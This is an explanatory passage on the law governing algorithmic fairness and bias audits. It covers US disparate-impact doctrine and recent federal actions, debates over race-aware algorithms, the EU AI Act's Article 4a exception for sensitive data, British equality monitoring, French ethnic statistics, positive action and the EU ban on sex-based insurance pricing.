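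Their legal basis is Griggs v. Duke Power, a 1971 case about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The Supreme Court held that Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, forbade the requirements even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Workers must show which practice causes the gap. If the employer justifies that practice, workers can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

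An employer can also break the law by how it responds to a gap between groups, as New Haven did after giving firefighters written promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The ten highest scorers were all white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

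In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for firefighters whose city had discarded their exam results because of race. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the city also needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that an equally good alternative existed. An employer that finds a racial gap in its hiring software's rankings therefore can't discard them because of the gap alone.

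The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Much of the debate over algorithms depends on how far that permission extends.

### The Harvard ruling and public bodies

Public bodies face a stricter standard than private companies because the Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws. A government that classifies people by race must have a compelling reason and must use race no more than that reason requires, a test called strict scrutiny.

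In 2023 the Supreme Court applied this test to the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and struck both down. Harvard is private, but a law covering organizations that receive federal money holds it to the same standard. The Court found that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for judges to measure, that the programs had no clear end point, and that favoring some applicants necessarily disadvantaged others. It also criticized categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" as too broad or arbitrary. Fairness audits have the same problem. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it shows something about the applicant's character or ability.

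Under the ruling, a public college would have difficulty justifying different cutoffs for each race solely to equalize outcomes. One remaining justification is remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The ruling did not decide what private employers may do under Title VII or what lenders may do under the credit law, but its reasoning influences arguments about both.

### The executive order and the attack on disparate impact

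In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Justice Department later repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organizations that receive federal money, and it presented its June 2026 opinion on employment as a further step in carrying out the order.

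That opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues mainly that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race. The FTC makes the same argument and quotes the law professor Gail Heriot. She had not had to pay the $10,000 she offered to give to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.

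The point about job requirements is persuasive, but it shows only that a gap can't prove discrimination by itself. The employer's defense is meant to separate justified gaps from unjustified ones. Critics of disparate impact reply that the defense is too expensive and uncertain to reassure employers. The 1978 guidelines do require extensive documentation, with up to 34 "essential" items for a single kind of study.

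The opinion would relax those demands and make claims much harder to win. A practice would only need to be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks were related to the job. Workers would have to prove that an alternative was just as effective and no more expensive. An employer could then keep a screening model that predicts performance slightly better than another model, even if the other model has a much smaller gap between groups.

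Courts don't have to follow the opinion. Neither an agency nor the president can repeal what Congress wrote into Title VII (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026), and workers can still sue (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). The National Women's Law Center (2026) argues that the opinion contradicts both Title VII and decades of court decisions. The law firm Epstein Becker Green concludes in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion is "not an obituary" for the doctrine.

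The Justice Department's memo has nevertheless made employers less sure whether to keep testing their hiring tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines. Withdrawing them would remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule but leave New York City's separate audit law in place.

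### When a race-aware algorithm discriminates

Legal scholars disagree about whether a developer who uses race to correct an algorithm has treated anyone differently because of race. The best-known work on this question all predates the Harvard ruling.

In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang warn that courts may regard many fairness methods as affirmative action. A fixed adjustment for each group, for example, resembles the 20 points that the University of Michigan once gave minority applicants, a policy the Supreme Court struck down in 2003. They recommend relying on cases about government contracts, in which courts have allowed race-based remedies supported by evidence of the government's own past discrimination. The Harvard ruling supports their warning but does not rule out this approach. The approach suits a city with a documented history of discrimination better than a new lender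 with no history.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Pauline Kim (2022) disputes the starting point of this analysis. She argues that a method needs special justification only if it discriminates, and that many race-aware methods don't. If a model underrates Black applicants because of faulty data, then in her view correcting the fault doesn't deprive white applicants of anything they were entitled to.

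Hellman makes a narrower argument in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She distinguishes between using race to judge a person and using it to decide which other facts to rely on. The cancer model that gave family history less weight for Black patients partly used race in the second way, but it also adjusted risk for race directly.

Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, concludes that employers can lawfully build some race-aware fairness constraints into their algorithms. He also has to address a 1991 provision that forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. This appears to rule out algorithms with separate cutoffs for each group. A constraint applied in training is easier to defend because there is no earlier score to adjust.

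The opposing view is that the law forbids any decision that would have been different if the person's race had been different. The Office of Legal Counsel applies such a test to credit. Hellman's distinction is no defense under this test, because changing an applicant's race would change the weights and could change the result. In its employment opinion, the office goes further and argues that even a neutral rule is intentional discrimination if someone adopts it to alter the racial balance. It cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a challenge to a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, which a lower court had upheld. The office's position therefore goes beyond what the Court has clearly decided.

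Scholars also disagree about when an algorithm can be corrected for discrimination. *Accountable Algorithms* (Joshua Kroll and colleagues, 2017) reads Ricci as making it risky to correct an algorithm's results after the fact, and advises developers to address discrimination in the original design. In a reply published the same year, Kim argues that Ricci does not stop an employer from auditing an algorithm and changing it for future applicants. New Haven's firefighters had already studied for the exam and earned their scores, whereas future applicants have no results to lose.

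Kim's position is strongest when a developer can show an error by comparison with a better measurement, as researchers did with the oximeter. It is much weaker when the only evidence of error is that two groups have different acceptance rates, because the correction is hard to distinguish from racial balancing.

### The legal risk at each stage

An organization takes little legal risk when it uses knowledge about groups to set a standard that applies to everyone. An employer who learns that the minority's most talented students choose engineering can invite engineers of every race to apply. Using a similarity metric that treats the minority's engineers like the majority's economists is far riskier, because it means judging the same degree differently by race. A public body also takes a risk if it sets a neutral standard to change the racial mix of the people it selects.

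The law is least settled on using group membership to train a model. Every applicant faces the same finished rule, which helps the developer's legal case. The safest use is probably to keep the model from giving proxies the weight that race would have had, since this reduces race's influence on the decision. A method that rewards long hair in order to hire more women is legally riskier, because it favors a neutral trait for its connection with sex. In credit, the CFPB's new commentary covers proxies that lenders design to advantage or disadvantage a group. Most non-mortgage lenders would also have to train on estimates of group membership.

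Using race or sex in the decision itself carries the most legal risk. Separate cutoffs by race are disparate treatment on almost any reading of the credit law, and in employment they conflict with the 1991 provision. If a public body used them, courts would apply strict scrutiny. Private programs are vulnerable too. In 2024 a federal appeals court used an 1866 law against racial discrimination in contracts to block a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The rules for age are looser, since Regulation B allows a statistically sound credit score to use age as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over.

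Auditing changes nobody's outcome, so it is hard to describe as disparate treatment. The risks come from collecting the data and from what the results show. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so a lender that finds a large gap and ignores it may create evidence against itself. A lender that stops testing takes a different risk. The credit law protects companies that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, but it does not protect them from claims under the Fair Housing Act. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a legal reason to test, and they have the data to do it. A credit card company in a state without its own disparate-impact law has neither.

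## European and British law on collecting and using group membership

US credit law mostly stops lenders from asking about race. European Union law goes further and by default forbids any organization from recording a person's ethnicity. Since July 2026 an exception has let companies and public bodies process such data to find and correct bias in AI systems. Britain has a broader exception, and France restricts ethnic statistics more tightly.

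### Two laws that pull in opposite directions

EU directives ban discrimination on six grounds. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately forbids organizations to process special category data unless an exception applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces the list, which covers ethnicity and race, health, genetics, sexual orientation and sex life, religion and philosophical belief, politics, membership of a trade union, and biometric data used to identify someone. The two lists overlap only in part:

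| Ground of discrimination | Special category data? |
|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes |
| Disability | Yes, as health data |
| Sexual orientation | Yes |
| Sex | No |
| Age | No |

An employer can therefore check hiring software for bias against women under the ordinary data rules, but a check for ethnic bias needs an exception. Explicit consent is one, but it counts only if people can refuse freely, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will hurt their chances. The other relevant exceptions depend on an EU or national law. According to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), no national law appeared to allow this kind of testing before the AI Act, so the GDPR effectively banned it in many situations.

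Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses, as US lenders do, probably doesn't avoid the ban. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data count as special category data even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, as when the name of someone's partner reveals their sexual orientation.

Van Bekkum gives an example based on an audit of the Dutch student-finance agency. Students who live with their parents get a smaller grant, so the agency looks for those who falsely claim to have moved out. Its system uses students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. It doesn't use ethnicity, but the agency can't tell whether these factors act as proxies for ethnicity without knowing the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode would not be enough, because they describe residents in general and not students with grants.

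In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could, and had to, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum notes that the company still lacked the legal exception it needed to do so.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The AI Act of 2024 was the EU's first attempt to solve this problem. Article 10 requires the providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training and test data for bias, and Article 10(5) let them process special category data for that purpose. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing.

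Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, deleted it six days earlier and put Article 4a in its place. The new article covers more organizations, though the final version is stricter than the European Commission first proposed:

| | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
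|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

The maker of a hiring tool may already use ethnicity data to check for bias, but Article 10 won't require it to check until 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the requirement starts on 2 August 2028.

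### The conditions in Article 4a

Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, may use the exception only for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. One example in the regulation's preamble is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licenses and could shut certain groups out of public services. Breeze could probably use the exception too.

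Every organization that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organization applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the organization controls and documents their access.
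- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The first condition is less of an obstacle than it looks. Van Bekkum points out that a developer needs a sample of real data to make realistic synthetic data, and so may need the exception anyway.

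Van Bekkum infers from rulings about data retention that the "strictly necessary" test requires a provider to say precisely which biases it is looking for, choose the least intrusive method and use a subsample where that is enough. Statistics can help to justify the sample size. In the earlier audit example, labels for 400 minority applicants gave a 93% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, so an employer with 5,000 minority applicants would struggle to explain why it needed labels for all of them.

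The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with good auditing, because an independent auditor is another party. So is the regulator in a scheme that splits each encrypted label in two. Van Bekkum interprets the same wording in Article 10(5) as prohibiting data-sharing platforms but allowing a provider to receive data from a body that already holds them lawfully, such as a national statistics office.

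An organization also needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for processing personal data. Van Bekkum thought the most plausible ground was the duty to examine datasets, because a legal obligation counts as a ground. But Article 4a states that it creates no such duty for deployers or providers of lower-risk systems. A private company in that position would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests", a ground that gives people the right to object. If many people object, the remaining sample may no longer be representative.

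### Correction without use in decisions

Article 4a allows processing only to detect and correct bias. It doesn't expressly forbid using ethnicity in decisions about individuals, but its conditions almost rule that out. A system with a separate cutoff for each ethnic group needs every applicant's ethnicity for as long as it runs, but Article 4a requires the organization to delete this data once it has corrected the bias.

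Audits easily meet these conditions, as do methods that use labels in training and discard them before making any real decisions. EU law therefore encourages developers to use training-only methods, which can work by rewarding proxies for group membership, such as long hair. The law may protect people's data but make the correction less precise.

Deletion also makes new bias harder to notice. A company that retrains its model every year would have to collect labels again for each check, and could not consult the old ones if a rejected applicant complained.

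### Too wide or too narrow

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which represent the EU's privacy regulators, responded to the Commission's draft in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) and supported a wider exception in principle. They reasoned that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people in the sample, but that undetected bias may harm many more people once a system is in use. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete.

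The authorities objected to the loose wording. They wanted "strictly necessary" restored for everyone, examples of lower-risk systems that would justify such processing, and a limit to cases where the possible harm is "sufficiently serious". National governments also wanted tighter limits, Agence Europe reported from a working document of February 2026. The final text restores strict necessity and gives permits as an example, but it has no separate test of seriousness.

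Van Bekkum criticised Article 10(5) for covering too little. Deployers could not use it, although they know most about how a system affects people in practice. It also covered only bias in the datasets used for development, not bias from the algorithm or its users. If most of Breeze's bias came from its users' preferences, for example, correcting a dataset would not remove it. Van Bekkum thought lawmakers had deliberately ruled out continuous monitoring to stop companies from holding sensitive data indefinitely.

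Article 4a fully resolves the first criticism but only partly resolves the second. Its permission for deployers and lower-risk systems does not mention datasets, but its permission for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the Article 10 duties, which concern datasets. On van Bekkum's reading of those duties, the maker of a hiring tool may have less freedom to look for bias than the maker of a dating app, which is hard to defend because hiring tools can do more damage.

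A larger gap is that Article 4a covers only AI. An employer may rely on it to test its software for ethnic bias, but not to test its human interviewers, and perhaps not to test a simple points formula.

### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

The Commission published two proposals on 19 November 2025, both known as the "Digital Omnibus". One became the regulation that contains Article 4a. The other would amend the GDPR itself and is not yet law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks this second proposal.

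National governments agreed their position on the GDPR proposal on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that Parliament had not yet agreed its own position and that final negotiations cannot start until it does. The governments' version would allow some use of sensitive data in training AI models, with new safeguards. This provision serves a different purpose from Article 4a, since a developer could benefit from it without ever checking for discrimination.

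The governments rejected a plan to narrow the definition of personal data, which the two data protection authorities had also opposed. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the campaign group EDRi welcomed an earlier compromise but still urged lawmakers to reject the whole proposal. In November, Turki (2026) reported in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* on a study by a trade-union research institute, which concluded that the Commission's version would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the existing right to see their own data.

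### Britain's equality-monitoring exception

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception for equality monitoring. An organization may process data on ethnicity, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation if it needs them to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, and if the aim is to promote or maintain that equality.

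The exception covers any decision-maker, so a British employer can use the same records to compare its software with its interviewers. It explicitly bars an organization from using the data for decisions about a particular person, a limit that Article 4a only implies. The organization also may not process the data in a way likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and it must stop using a person's data if they ask in writing. It must keep a document explaining how it complies with the data protection principles.

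This is close to the arrangement that auditing requires, in which labels are available for measurement but not used in the decision. The optional questions that the British regulator found at the end of many online applications are lawful, but they leave gaps in the data because people can decline to answer.

### France's restrictions on ethnic statistics

The French constitution guarantees equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and French institutions have long treated official ethnic categories as a threat to that principle. In 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made it easier for researchers to collect data on ethnic origin. It held that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

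Researchers therefore rely on facts such as the nationality and birthplace of a person and their parents. From these they can learn a good deal about recent immigrants and their children, but much less about discrimination against Black people whose grandparents were born in France, or against people from overseas territories who have always been French.

Another French method needs no records. Researchers send employers matched applications under French-sounding and North African-sounding names and compare the replies. This can expose discrimination at the application stage, much as changing a name can expose it in a chatbot. The method can't show how an employer's real applicants fared, or whether the employer's software gives too much weight to something those applicants have in common.

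Article 4a applies directly in France, because an EU regulation needs no national law to take effect. It is unclear how French regulators will reconcile it with the 2007 decision.

### Limits on positive action

Even when a company has lawfully found a gap between groups, the law limits what it may do about it. Choosing someone because of their ethnicity or sex is direct discrimination, which EU law rarely excuses. Its main exception for preferential treatment is positive action, meaning measures to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. The directives allow member states to adopt such measures but don't require them to, so an employer whose national law doesn't provide for them has a weaker legal basis for using them.

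The Court of Justice set the limits in three cases about jobs for women:

- In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were underrepresented.
- In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar German rule because the employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him.
- In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a post to a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex.

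An employer can therefore use group membership to break a tie between candidates, provided that it considers each of them individually. Using separate cutoffs for each group goes much further, because it means choosing some candidates over others with higher scores. An employer could argue that the candidates are equally qualified because the scores understate one group's ability, but it would need good evidence of that error.

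Exact ties are also rare when software scores people to two decimal places. An employer could create more ties by sorting scores into broad bands, but a tribunal may not accept that everyone in a band is equally qualified. British law lets employers prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group only if that person is as qualified as the rival. In 2019 an employment tribunal ruled against Cheshire Police, which had treated 127 candidates who passed its interview as equally qualified and then favored some of them because of protected traits. The tribunal found that the candidates were not equally qualified.

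### The ban on insurance prices based on sex

EU law has also banned the use of group membership where it improved predictions. A 2004 directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums, but let member states exempt them if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down this exemption because it had no end date and so could defeat the directive's goal of equal treatment. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer the same price on new contracts to men and women who are otherwise alike.

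The ruling did not stop insurers from using other facts that correlate with sex. Suppose that a car insurer has 100 builders, 90 of them men, and 100 nurses, 90 of them women. Men cost it €1,200 a year in claims and women €800, whatever their job. If the insurer can't use sex and sets prices by occupation, the prices become:

| | Expected claims | Price by sex | Price by occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
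| Male builder | €1,200 | €1,200 | €1,160 |
| Female builder | €800 | €800 | €1,160 |
| Male nurse | €1,200 | €1,200 | €840 |
| Female nurse | €800 | €800 | €840 |

Men still pay €256 more than women on average, down from €400. The female builder now pays €320 more than the male nurse, although she is the safer driver.

The Commission's guidelines on the ruling try to prevent this. An insurer may use a factor that correlates with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, only if the factor itself affects the risk. Occupation fails that test here, because builders and nurses of the same sex cost the same to insure. But the insurer or its supervisor can find this out only by comparing men and women within each occupation, which requires knowing their sex. The guidelines let insurers continue to collect that information, and insurers don't need Article 4a to use it because sex is not special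 category data. They would need Article 4a to check whether occupation stands in for ethnicity, which is special category data.
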